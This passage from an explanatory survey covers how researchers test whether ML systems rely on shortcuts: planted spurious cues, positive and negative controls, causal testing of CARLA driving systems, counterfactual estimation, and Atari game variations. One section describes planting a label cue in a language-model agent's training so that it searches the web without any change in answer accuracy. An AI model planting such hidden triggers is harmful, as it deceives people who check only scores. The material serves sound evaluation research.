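Volodin and colleagues also worked out how rare the exceptions to a shortcut must be before a model relies on it instead of the true cause. Suppose noise makes the true cause give a wrong prediction with probability p, while the shortcut is wrong only in a state that takes n particular moves in a row to reach. An agent that chooses randomly between two actions reaches that state in about one episode out of 2^n, so a model fitted to its rollouts will rely on the shortcut roughly when 1/2^n is less than p. When p is 5%, five moves are enough.

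Software can handle much of the construction. *CausalPlayground* (Sauter, Acar and Plaat, 2024) presents a Python library in which the designer writes each equation of an SCM directly. In its example, U is a random number between 3 and 8, A = U + 5, and Effect = 2A. Without intervention, A lies between 8 and 13 and Effect between 16 and 26. Under do(Effect = A + 1), Effect lies between 9 and 14. An intervention can set a variable to a constant or to any function that doesn't create a loop of causes. The library can also turn an SCM into a reinforcement-learning environment, or generate many random SCMs so that a result doesn't depend on a single graph.

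### Planting a shortcut that the model will learn

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in the training of a language-model agent with two tools, web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems. In one run, the team put a label that looked like a web-index entry before every factual question but no mathematics problem. They then gave the trained agent new mathematics problems with and without the label. On school-level problems, it searched the web 40.1% of the time with the label and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was nearly the same (83.0% and 84.4%), so scoring only the answers would not have revealed the shortcut.

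The strength of the correlation matters. The team used a different cue, an instruction about how to format the final answer, and varied the share of training examples with the cue that were factual questions. They then measured how much the cue increased searches on a harder set of mathematics problems.

| Share of cue-bearing examples that were factual | Increase in searches caused by the cue |
|---|---|
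| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

This looks like a threshold between 70% and 80%, but each row comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues also leave open whether other cues would behave the same way. A designer who just needs a model with a shortcut should probably start at 100%, where the cue and the right factor agree in every training example.

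Even a perfect correlation doesn't guarantee the model learns the shortcut. When the team put code-like cues on the mathematics problems, the agent made few extra Python calls on factual questions. During training, its accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. That is plausible, but they compared only two tasks, which differ in many other ways. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like cues on factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points.

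### Positive and negative controls

When a test finds no reliance on a shortcut, either the system is sound or the test is too weak. A positive control helps distinguish these cases. It is a model deliberately trained to use a shortcut, which a working test must detect. A negative control is a change that should not affect the system's output, so any response to it points to a fault in the system or the test.

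In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used positive controls to check explanation methods, which are meant to show what a model's prediction depends on. In one case they took real hand X-rays, which the model had to sort by age group, and pasted a hospital tag on every image from the youngest group. They also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background.

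They then checked that each model had learned its shortcut. They added the tag to untagged images that the model had placed in older age groups, and measured the share that moved to the youngest group. A model counted as a positive control if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if the share was below 0.1 for every planted signal and every group.

Some explanation methods could reveal the tag or the stripes to a tester who already suspected them, but they were less effective with the blur. None could reliably reveal a signal that the tester didn't know about. Some also wrongly indicated that normal models relied on the tag. The team could recognise these errors only because they had normal models to compare. In a study with 200 participants, none of the methods helped people who had not heard about the planted signals.

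Yang and colleagues also used comparison models. The web-index label increased searches on the school-level problems by 39.2 points in the agent trained with it, but by only 0.1 points before training and 1.4 points after training without it. The label alone therefore didn't prompt the searches. When they kept the label in training but penalised tool calls that a second model judged unnecessary, the effect disappeared.

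*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a simpler positive control from CartPole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent normally receives four numbers that describe the cart and the pole. A wrapper, a layer of software that changes what the agent receives from the environment, adds eight more. These indicate the best action during training and turn into noise at test. One agent received all 12 numbers and another only the original four.

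| Version of the task | Agent | Score in training conditions | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | all 12 numbers | 416 | 15 |
| Standard pole | original 4 | 500 | 500 |
| Long pole | all 12 numbers | 460 | 23 |
| Long pole | original 4 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy pole | all 12 numbers | 490 | 14 |
| Heavy pole | original 4 | 346 | 347 |

Any test of reliance should catch the agent given 12 numbers. The agent given four shows that the task can still be solved when the shortcut fails, but withholding numbers isn't a general remedy, because the designers already knew which ones to withhold. Noise also measures reliance only coarsely. If a tester instead made the extra numbers indicate the wrong action, an agent that followed them would consistently take that action, which would be more specific evidence than a low score.

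*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a negative control for a robot that handles blocks. Changing a block's colour shouldn't change the robot's actions, but changing its mass should. Testing both is better than testing either alone, because a robot that ignores every change would pass the colour test.

### Three degrees of known structure

Researchers use the phrase "known causal structure" for three situations, which support different conclusions.

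The strongest case is a world whose author wrote the whole SCM, as in CausalPlayground or in texts that a program generates from an SCM. The tester can calculate the true effect of any factor on the outcome, separate direct from total effects, and compare both with how much the system relies on that factor. The tester also knows variables that the agent cannot observe. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues built games in which a hidden coin toss at the start of each episode determines the best action, and the agent receives only noisy hints. In the simplest game, a standard agent succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 98.9% for an agent that knew the result of the toss. A third agent inferred the result from the hints and succeeded 99.4% of the time, but its inference module had been trained on the true results, which only the world's author can supply.

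A tester can set variables in a physics engine or a game, but the causal graph remains implicit in the program. Ahmed and colleagues draw only a fragment of the graph for their robot, with arrows to a block's next position from its mass, its current position and the movement of a finger. The graph is also implicit in altered Atari games and mock online shops. In these environments, the tester can measure the total effect of each adjustable variable on the system's decisions, but often cannot tell which causal path produced it. For instance, a heavier block moves differently when the robot touches it, so changing the mass also changes the robot's later observations. Learned simulators provide even less information about the graph, because nobody wrote their rules.

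When testers edit real records, everything except the edit is real, but they know only what the edit changed. If adding a tag to an X-ray changes the diagnosis, the model responds to the tag. When the testers planted the tag themselves, they also know that it does not affect the right answer. For a feature that was already in the records, Adebayo and colleagues note that an expert in the field has to decide whether it is spurious. A model that ignores the planted tag may still rely on other shortcuts in the original images.

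### Reliance and graph discovery

Environments described as causal benchmarks can test two abilities. A reliance test measures whether a system's decisions depend on the right factors, while a discovery test measures whether a learning method can recover the causal variables or the graph from data. Success at one doesn't imply success at the other, since a robot can respond correctly to a block's mass without being able to produce a graph, and a program can recover a graph without making any decisions.

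CausalWorld is closer to a reliance test. A simulated robot with three fingers pushes, lifts and stacks blocks to fill a goal shape, and its score is the share of the shape it fills. The tester can set the blocks' mass, size, colour and position, as well as friction, gravity and the goal. Each variable has two separate ranges, A for training and B for testing under new conditions. Block mass, for example, runs from 0.015 to 0.045 in A and from 0.045 to 0.1 in B.

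Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents, using three algorithms on four tasks, with three training regimes and five random seeds for each combination. They then evaluated the agents under 12 protocols of 200 episodes each. One protocol changed nothing, and five changed a single property: mass within A, mass within B, block size, starting position or goal position. The other six changed several properties at once.

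The agents could learn the three tasks that involve one block, but none learned to stack two. Agents trained with every property varying at once learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps. In the pushing task, agents trained with one fixed goal could handle new starting positions but did poorly with new goals, while agents trained with varying goals handled new ones well. The fixed-goal agents probably did poorly because they had never needed to use the information about where the goal was. If so, they were ignoring a relevant factor rather than relying on a wrong one.

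None of the 12 protocols changed colour alone, and such a negative control would have been meaningless because these agents had no information about colour. Ke, Didolkar and colleagues confirmed with the CausalWorld team that the agents had received numerical descriptions instead of images (*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Those descriptions include the blocks' positions and sizes but not their colours. The protocols also record success instead of actions, so a lower score with heavier blocks could just mean that the task had become harder. Ahmed and colleagues hoped that others would use CausalWorld for graph discovery, but reported no such experiment themselves.

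*CausalCity* (McDuff, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested causal discovery and forecasting in simulated traffic. The designer gives each car a starting point and a list of instructions, such as turning left at the next junction, and the car handles steering and braking. The designer also controls the traffic lights, the weather and the time of day, any of which can be a confounder. For example, a red light can make two cars stop together.

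In the experiments, some of the cars formed pairs. The follower in each pair had the same instructions as the leader but started behind it. The experiments tested how well two programs could recover these pairs from the cars' movements. The programs generally did worse than in a toy version with constant speeds and no traffic lights, and they did worse with more cars.

McDuff and colleagues treat the leader as a cause of the follower's movements, which is questionable because the follower would presumably still carry out its own instructions if a tester sent the leader down another street. The shared list of instructions would then be a confounder, and the leader would affect the follower only by getting in its way. A program that recovers these pairs has found that the cars move alike, but not that one causes the other's movements. The simulator could support a reliance test if a driving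 model controlled one of the cars, because a tester can run the same scene twice and change a single action. The team gives an example of such an intervention but reports no results from one.

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides more realistic images. Its 24 scenes show people in rooms, physical processes, robots and traffic. For each scene, the designers fix a causal graph, draw values for the variables in causal order, and use a rendering engine to produce images or video. The scenes have between three and about 100 variables, and users can change the causal structure. The benchmark tests discovery, because it measures whether a method can recover the causal variables from the images. Chen and colleagues found that existing methods still struggle with complex scenes.

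Ke and colleagues wanted to vary the causal graph, which CausalWorld and CausalCity allow only in part. In their chemistry environment, changing one block's colour can change the colours of other blocks, with probabilities the designer sets. The designer specifies a graph or has the software generate one at random, and can vary the number of blocks and the density of the arrows. The agent intervenes by setting a block's colour. In a companion physics environment, heavy blocks can push lighter ones, and the agent has to learn which colours indicate heavy blocks.

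Several kinds of neural network were trained on images from a random agent's rollouts and tested on how well they predicted what would happen next. This test measures indirectly whether the networks learned the causal structure, since they don't output a graph. Networks with separate modules for each object usually did best. In the physics environment, their score for identifying the correct state 10 steps ahead fell from over 90 with three blocks to about 50 with five. In the chemistry environment, graphs with long chains of causes were harder to learn than graphs in which each block affected at most one other.

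Ke and colleagues also used the trained networks to choose actions to move the blocks into a target arrangement. In the physics environment, most networks predicted fairly well but did only slightly better than random at this task, especially when there were more blocks.

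## How are causal effects estimated when the tester cannot set every factor?

In a grid world the tester can set any variable and replay any episode, but large simulators offer much less control. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. Runs took about 13 minutes on average, and the longest took over two hours, although each covered only a few minutes of simulated driving. Pedestrians move at random even when the seed is fixed, so the tester cannot replay a run exactly. CARLA also cannot place a pedestrian where another already stands, so a run may contain fewer than the tester asked for, and the log does not record how many there were. Factors also interact. An extra pedestrian causes a longer delay on a busy road because more cars have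 to stop.

The tester then has to extract causal effects from whatever runs exist, as epidemiologists do with patient records.

### Adjustment, effect modification and instruments

Adjustment removes the bias caused by a confounder that the tester has measured. *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car's target speed and its distance from the centre of the lane, which both depend on the type of road. If most fast runs are on motorways and most slow ones are on winding roads, where cars drift further at any given speed, driving faster seems to keep the car closer to the centre. Comparing fast and slow runs on the same type of road removes this bias. The adjustment formula from the maze experiment then averages these comparisons over the road types.

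With many variables, testers usually fit a regression instead:

Y = aX + bZ + c

Here X is the factor, Y is the outcome and Z is the confounder. The coefficient *a* estimates the effect of raising X by one unit while Z stays the same. This works if the tester has measured enough variables to remove all the confounding and if the equation has the right form. The data must also contain every relevant combination of factor and confounder values, a condition called positivity. If no run was both fast and on a winding road, the regression still produces a number for that case, but only by extrapolation.

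Effect modification means that the size of an effect depends on another variable. The usual remedy is to add a product term:

Y = aX + bZ + cXZ + d

Raising X by one unit now changes Y by a + cZ. Suppose each extra pedestrian delays the car by 1 second on an empty road, plus 0.05 seconds for each other vehicle on the road. With 100 other vehicles, the delay per pedestrian is then 6 seconds. Without the product term, the regression would give a single figure for the delay per pedestrian, which would depend on how busy the roads were in the data. The tester has to know which variables interact, and roughly how.

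Instrumental variables can help when nobody has measured the confounder. An instrument Z is a variable that affects X, has no connection with the hidden confounder, and affects Y only through X. If all the relations are linear, the effect of Z on Y is the product of two effects, that of Z on X and that of X on Y. Dividing gives the one the tester wants:

effect of X on Y = (effect of Z on Y) / (effect of Z on X)

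Suppose a tester wants to know how much real time CARLA takes to compute one simulated second. Heavy traffic makes a drive last longer and each simulated second slower to compute, so unrecorded traffic is a confounder. Route length can serve as the instrument. If an extra kilometre adds 100 simulated seconds and 500 real seconds, each simulated second takes 5 real seconds to compute.

The data can show whether the instrument affects X, but the tester has to judge the other two conditions mostly from their own knowledge. For example, if longer routes tended to pass through busier streets, the ratio would be wrong. If the instrument is weak, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in it have a large effect on the result.

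### Three requirements tested in CARLA

Foster and colleagues work on testing programs whose correct output nobody knows. An older approach, metamorphic testing, checks how the output changes when the input changes. A tester who doesn't know the sine of x can still check that it equals the sine of π − x. For programs with random behaviour, the tester runs each of two settings many times and compares the results, which requires a new set of controlled runs for every property. Clark, Prifling and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software*, proposed using existing runs. The tester draws a graph of the causal relations the program should have, states the expected effect, and estimates the actual effect from those runs, making the adjustments the graph requires. Their motivating example was Covasim, an epidemic model that governments used for COVID-19 policy. It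 has 64 input parameters, and its larger runs can take hours.

Foster and colleagues added effect modification and instruments to this method. They drew a causal graph for CARLA from its documentation and their own knowledge. In the graph, weather, car model, route length, and the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians are inputs that share no causes, and infractions, scores and running times are outputs. The team tested a trained and a privileged version of two driving systems, TCP and CARLA Garage. The trained version drives from sensor data, while the privileged version has direct access to information such as the positions of other road users. They used the sets of 300 and 132 routes that came with the two systems, and each run ended at the first infraction.

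The first requirement was that CARLA's scoring applies the right penalties. The published formula multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor (0.7 for running a red light, for instance) and by the share of the route spent inside the lane. The testers could not make the car run a red light on demand, so they grouped existing runs by infraction and estimated the penalty within each group. Every estimate matched the published value to three decimals. When they ignored the share of the route spent outside the lane, which modifies the effect, two correct penalties failed the test, one with an estimate of 0.482 instead of 0.600. This was an easy case because the score contains no noise and the published formula supplied the exact form of the regression.

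The second requirement was that the model of car should not affect infractions. Every system drove each route in both a Lincoln and a BMW Isetta, a much smaller car. The trained versions of TCP and CARLA Garage, which had trained only in the Lincoln, both failed because their average penalty factors were 0.111 and 0.112 lower in the BMW, respectively. The privileged version of CARLA Garage passed, but the privileged version of TCP failed because it did slightly better in the BMW, by 0.013. The team traced this causal effect not to the quality of the driving but to scenarios that start the car in a position that already counts as an infraction, which happened less often with the smaller car.

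The team then repeated the analysis with only the first half of the routes for the Lincoln and the second half for the BMW. All four verdicts stayed the same, and every estimate changed by 0.01 or less. The team takes this as evidence that the method works on uncontrolled data. But the regression did not adjust for the route, so the result depended on the two halves being about equally difficult. If the harder routes had been in the second half, the BMW would have looked worse for that reason alone.

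The third requirement was that a newer version of CARLA should not run more slowly. The team used route length as the instrument. To check the result, they modified TCP to vary and record the traffic, and they worked out the traffic in CARLA Garage from its code. This let them adjust for traffic directly. The table gives the real seconds needed for each simulated second in the old and new versions.

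| System | Instrument | Adjusted for traffic | No adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, trained | 4.47 → 6.83 | 4.52 → 6.68 | 4.52 → 6.68 |
| TCP, privileged | 3.89 → 6.31 | 3.84 → 6.18 | 3.83 → 6.18 |
| CARLA Garage, trained | 6.41 → 8.52 | 6.78 → 9.01 | 6.78 → 9.01 |
| CARLA Garage, privileged | 7.75 → 8.38 | 7.16 → 7.81 | 7.16 → 7.81 |

With the instrument, the new version failed for all four systems. With direct adjustment, it passed for the privileged version of CARLA Garage because the 95% intervals for the old and new versions overlapped slightly. Passing a version because the intervals overlap is too lenient. If the two sets of runs are independent, the interval for the difference is about 0.15 to 1.15 seconds, which is still a clear slowdown.

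The median error was 0.31 with the instrument but only 0.001 with no adjustment, so traffic barely confounded the comparison. In CARLA Garage, traffic could hardly have confounded it, because every run had 120 vehicles and at most one pedestrian. The experiment therefore shows that an instrument can give a usable verdict with some loss of precision, but not that it can remove a serious bias. Foster and colleagues reply that a tester without the traffic counts could not have known that the bias was small.

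Other researchers let software learn the causal graph from data. Giamattei and colleagues use a learned graph to predict which new driving scenarios will cause safety violations, and run only those. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extracts graphs from completed runs to decide which vehicles to alter next. Foster and colleagues object that a learned graph describes what a program does, including its bugs, so it cannot define what the program should do. This objection matters much less for finding crashes than for judging whether behaviour is correct. Hand-drawn graphs can also be wrong. *Applications of Causality in Software Testing* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) reviews 27 studies and lists misspecified models and untested assumptions among the recurring problems.

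### Counterfactuals for a single random episode

The methods above estimate average effects, but after a crash, people usually ask about one episode, such as whether the car would still have crashed if it had braked. When chance affects the outcome, even unlimited experiments may not answer that question.

Suppose a robot can go left or right, and reaches its goal half the time either way. Here are two programs that could produce this result:

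- Program 1 tosses a coin. On heads the robot succeeds whichever way it goes, and on tails it fails whichever way it goes.
- Program 2 also tosses a coin. On heads only the left path is open, and on tails only the right path is open.

Under both programs, P(success | do(left)) and P(success | do(right)) are 0.5, so no experiment that runs each episode once can distinguish the programs. But if the robot went left and succeeded, it would have succeeded by going right under program 1 and failed under program 2.

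Experiments can at least narrow the range of answers. If a treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, then between 37.5% and 62.5% of the treated survivors would have survived without it. To get a single figure, epidemiologists often assume monotonicity, which here means that the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. The 50% who would survive without treatment are then all among the 80% who would survive with it, so the answer is 50/80, or 62.5%. The assumption is often plausible, but no data can confirm it.

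With more than two outcomes, monotonicity no longer applies directly. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes and two actions:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under action a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under action a′ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

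A program can choose an outcome by laying the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and checking where a random number falls. If action a led to outcome 2, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under a′, the same number gives outcome 3 if the outcomes are laid out in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. The order doesn't change any outcome's probability. A tester who replays a simulated episode with the same random numbers gets a definite answer, but that answer may depend on the arbitrary order the programmer chose.

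Outcome 3 is also a strange answer, because a′ makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that excludes such cases, called counterfactual stability. Another outcome can replace the observed one only if its probability rises by a larger factor, or falls by a smaller one. For two outcomes, this condition implies monotonicity. Their Gumbel-max model satisfies it by choosing the outcome j with the largest value of

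log p_j + g_j, where g_j = −log(−log u_j)

Here p_j is the probability of outcome j and each u_j is a separate random number between 0 and 1. To answer a counterfactual question, the method draws many sets of g values that are consistent with what happened, substitutes the probabilities under the other action, and finds the largest value again. In the example, only outcome 4 can replace outcome 2. Under the model, there is a 77% chance that the result would still have been outcome 2 and a 23% chance that it would have been outcome 4.

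The Gumbel-max model is an assumption that testers cannot check against data. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) introduces alternatives that software can tune to reduce the variance of counterfactual effect estimates, but lower variance is not evidence that a mechanism is correct.

Oberst and Sontag used their model to find errors in a treatment policy for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In their simulator, a patient has four vital signs and can receive three treatments. The patient dies if at least three signs are abnormal, and goes home once all four are normal and treatment has stopped. A simulated physician with full information treated 1,000 patients, choosing a random alternative 5% of the time. The researchers then removed blood glucose and diabetes from the records, fitted a model to the remaining data, and trained a new policy on that model.

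Three methods, including the counterfactual one, estimated from the records that the new policy would do better than the physician. When the researchers ran it in the simulator, it did much worse. The counterfactuals were still useful because they identified individual patients to examine. About 10% of the 1,000 patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. The full record of one of them revealed a flaw in the policy, which would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model had wrongly predicted a quick discharge because it had no glucose data.

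### Who checks the estimators?

Because the true effect is usually unknown, developers mostly test causal methods on simulated data. They write an SCM, generate data from it, and give a method only the data. They can then compare the method's estimate with the true effect, or the method's graph with the true graph. A common score for graphs is the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to make the method's graph match the true one.

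Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that simulated data can accidentally reveal the causal order. In a chain where each variable equals the previous one plus independent noise with a variance of 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so sorting the variables by variance recovers that order. To measure this pattern in any graph, the team calculated the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. This share averaged above 0.94 in typical simulated graphs, compared with the 0.5 expected by chance.

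The researchers then wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM did far worse. The leading methods had apparently relied on variance as a shortcut, which is the kind of flaw causal tests are meant to expose. In a real protein data set, the share of causal paths running from lower to higher variance was only 0.57. Variance also depends on the units of measurement, so switching from metres to millimetres could reverse an arrow in the inferred causal graph.

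Rescaling variables does not remove every clue to their causal order. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) shows that the share of a variable's variance that the other variables can explain also tends to rise along the causal order, whatever the units. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) addresses this by rescaling each variable as the data are generated, before it affects the next one. It is unclear how strong these patterns should be in a realistic benchmark. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites two real systems, a river network and a laboratory device, that are at opposite extremes in how consistently both variance and the explainable share rise along the causal order.

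Two years before Reisach and colleagues, Gentzel, Garant and Jensen argued in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019) that simulated data were not enough to evaluate causal methods. Researchers tend to generate data that fit their own method's assumptions, and they can include only influences they already know about. Gentzel, Garant and Jensen also objected to scoring graphs, because a wrong arrow counts the same whether the effect is large or negligible. They recommended comparing predicted and actual results of interventions in real systems. Only six of 91 papers that evaluated a causal method had done this.

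To show that it was feasible, they ran the same database queries under different settings, so they knew the result of each setting for every query. They then kept only one result per query and let features of the query influence which one, as a database administrator might. This produced confounded data with a known answer. They scored each method by the distance between the true and estimated distributions of the outcome O:

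½ Σ_o | P(O = o | do(T = t)) − P̂(O = o | do(T = t)) |

T is the setting and P̂ is the method's estimate. The team also generated artificial data from models fitted to the real data. For the database, three methods ranked substantially differently on the artificial data than on the real data. In a separate test on simulated data, the number of wrong arrows was only weakly related to the error in predicted effects. A tester could apply the same check to a driving simulator by making a small set of fully controlled runs, discarding some of them in a biased way, and seeing whether the estimator still finds the right effect.

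Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) defend synthetic experiments in *Position*, pointing out that real data never contain the counterfactual outcome and that only synthetic data let researchers vary one property at a time. The database queries come close to an exception, since each ran under every setting, but nothing similar exists for patients or road accidents.

Poinsot and colleagues also show that realistic data can be misleading. RealCause is a popular tool that fits a model to real data and generates new data with a known effect. On one data set with a true average effect of 4.02, the error reported in its original evaluation was 0.17. Poinsot and colleagues reproduced that figure, but across 100 versions of the data set the average error was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. The ranking of the methods under test also changed between versions.

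Another of their experiments uses the fact that different SCMs can produce the same data but different counterfactuals. They trained CausalNF, a leading method for counterfactuals, on data from two such SCMs. It consistently learned the same one, so its answers were badly wrong whenever the other was true. Nobody could have measured this error without a synthetic world. Poinsot and colleagues accept that synthetic data cannot include influences nobody has thought of, and Gentzel and colleagues never proposed abandoning such data. The two sides mainly disagree about which kind of evidence the field needs most.

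Work from 2026 mostly combines the two. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a guide to causal discovery in time series, recommends controlled synthetic experiments to diagnose failures, plus at least one real or partly real case. In *Composable Causality*, Ferdous and Gani (2026) provide a generator that lets a researcher change the noise, the missing data or the graph while keeping everything else fixed. It can also replay each run with the same noise after an intervention to get the exact effect. They measure the variance clue and remove it by rescaling.

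*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested causal discovery methods on real data and on 1,200 structural causal models (SCMs), some random and others modelled on real-world processes or scientific formulas. The best methods on one kind of data were often mediocre on another. Some newer methods are pretrained on large collections of simulated graphs, so a high score may only mean that the test graphs resemble the training graphs. Li and colleagues have therefore kept half of their SCMs private for future tests.

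## How can reliance on a shortcut be told from a task that has become harder?

An agent that scores lower in a changed environment may have relied on a factor that the change disrupted. But the change may also have made the task harder, as heavier blocks may have done in CausalWorld, or made the scene so unfamiliar that the agent would respond badly whatever it relied on. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ruled out difficulty by making the task easier. If an agent that has mastered a game does badly at an easier version, difficulty should not be the reason.

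### The frozen opponent in Pong

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one side has 21 points. The scores below are the agent's points minus its opponent's, so they range from −21 to 21. The computer opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This works very well in the original game.

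Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that game-playing agents use the opponent's position as a shortcut. They had built an agent whose decisions people can read. It extracts a list of objects from the screen, computes relations such as distances and speeds, and chooses its action with a decision tree. When the team hid the opponent from an ordinary neural-network agent but let the opponent play on, the agent could no longer catch the ball. They could fix the problem in the readable agent by removing the opponent's position from the distances it used.

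Importance maps had not revealed the problem. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In Pong, they highlighted both paddles and the ball, which are the objects a good player should watch. But a map doesn't show how the network uses an object, so an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent could both produce a map with all three highlighted.

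Testing this further meant modifying Pong, but the Atari games' source code is not openly available. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) therefore changed the console's memory while the game was running. This requires knowing which memory cell controls what. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle, but only changing cell 21 moves it, because the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step.

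The software makes the opponent "lazy" by holding its paddle still while the ball travels towards the agent. It compares the ball's current and previous positions to detect its direction, and keeps resetting the paddle to where it last hit the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the paddle moves normally again. The ball moves as before, so the agent's task of intercepting it has not changed, but the opponent's paddle no longer indicates where the ball is going.

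The team tested this on agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agents averaged 16.0 points in the original game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent, where random play scored −20.1.

### Agents and people on easier games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues extended the approach to 17 Atari games with about 30 variations (the paper gives both 30 and 32). They tested agents from several training algorithms on the variations without further training. They also recruited 160 people and analysed the results of 128 of them on 15 games. The agents did much worse on the easier versions but the people did not, and the team concluded that the agents consistently relied on shortcuts.

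The study measures the relative change in performance as

[(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

S is the player's score, R is the score of random play, and the subscripts stand for the modified and original games. Subtracting R adjusts for changes that make points easier or harder to get by luck. The last column below applies the formula to the study's Pong scores, assuming that random play scores −20.1 in both versions.

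| Player | Original Pong | Lazy opponent | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −87% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +61% |

IMPALA, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, produced a weaker player whose score fell by only three points. A network trained only on the original game can therefore cope with a frozen paddle, so it is less likely that the change was simply too strange for PPO. The human players' gain of 61% was also only three points, because they started close to random play. Their scores support the claim that the lazy opponent is no harder to play, but they did hardly better than PPO against it.

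### Easier for whom?

Removing an obstacle can make a game easier for people without making it easier for a learning algorithm. In the earlier HackAtari experiments, the team also trained new PPO agents directly on the changed games, which provides a useful check on this. The table shows four of their nine variations. The human scores are averages over at least three people.

| Change | PPO, original game | Same agents, changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People, original → changed |
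|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

In seven of the nine variations, including the first two in the table, the new agents scored about as well as PPO did on the original game, or better. Those variations were therefore learnable, and the original agents' lower scores on them were at least partly due to their training. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, however, the new agents scored zero, the same as random play.

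According to the team, people could now safely reach the end of the level in these two games, but the agents had never learned to do so because they had never been rewarded for it. The original agents had presumably earned their points from the enemies and barrels, which were now gone. Their scores of zero show that they had not learned to finish the level, but not that they were reading the wrong cue, as in Pong. A tester who counted both as the same kind of failure would overstate how often agents read the wrong cue.

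People also bring knowledge from outside the game. They know that a ball keeps moving when an opponent stands still, and that a level with fewer dangers is safer. Their success shows what general knowledge makes possible, but we can't use it to determine whether a network failed because it used a shortcut or because it had never seen such a scene.

Unfamiliar input alone can sharply reduce an agent's performance. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trimmed the empty border of the game's image, which shifted the objects without changing their positions relative to one another. PPO agents that played from pixels lost 88% of their performance. A simple network that received a list of objects instead of an image lost 85% to 93% when the researchers shuffled the list, even though the scene was identical. These agents arguably relied on absolute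 position or list order, but neither change made the game harder or broke a correlation between objects, so a drop of this size doesn't by itself show that an agent was following the wrong object.

In the same study, the pixel agents lost only 7% on a set of HackAtari variations, which seems inconsistent with the "huge performance drops" that Blüml, Tatai and colleagues reported. Differences in the variations and the scoring probably explain much of the gap. Derstroff and colleagues measured performance relative to the lowest possible score rather than random play, and averaged only the middle half of the results, so a collapse in a few games could have almost no effect on the average. Results for individual changes are more informative than either study's average.

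### Separating unfamiliarity from reliance

One way to check for unfamiliarity is to test agents that differ only in their input on the same change. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on Pong with six kinds of input. All six scored a perfect 21 in the original game, and none had faced a lazy opponent.

| Input | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
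|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | −4.38 | not reported |
| Objects shown, background removed | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| Objects as plain white boxes | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| Boxes marked by type of object | 8.25 | 21.00 |
| A separate image for each type | 12.44 | 21.00 |
| List of object properties, such as position | −21.00 | −20.88 |

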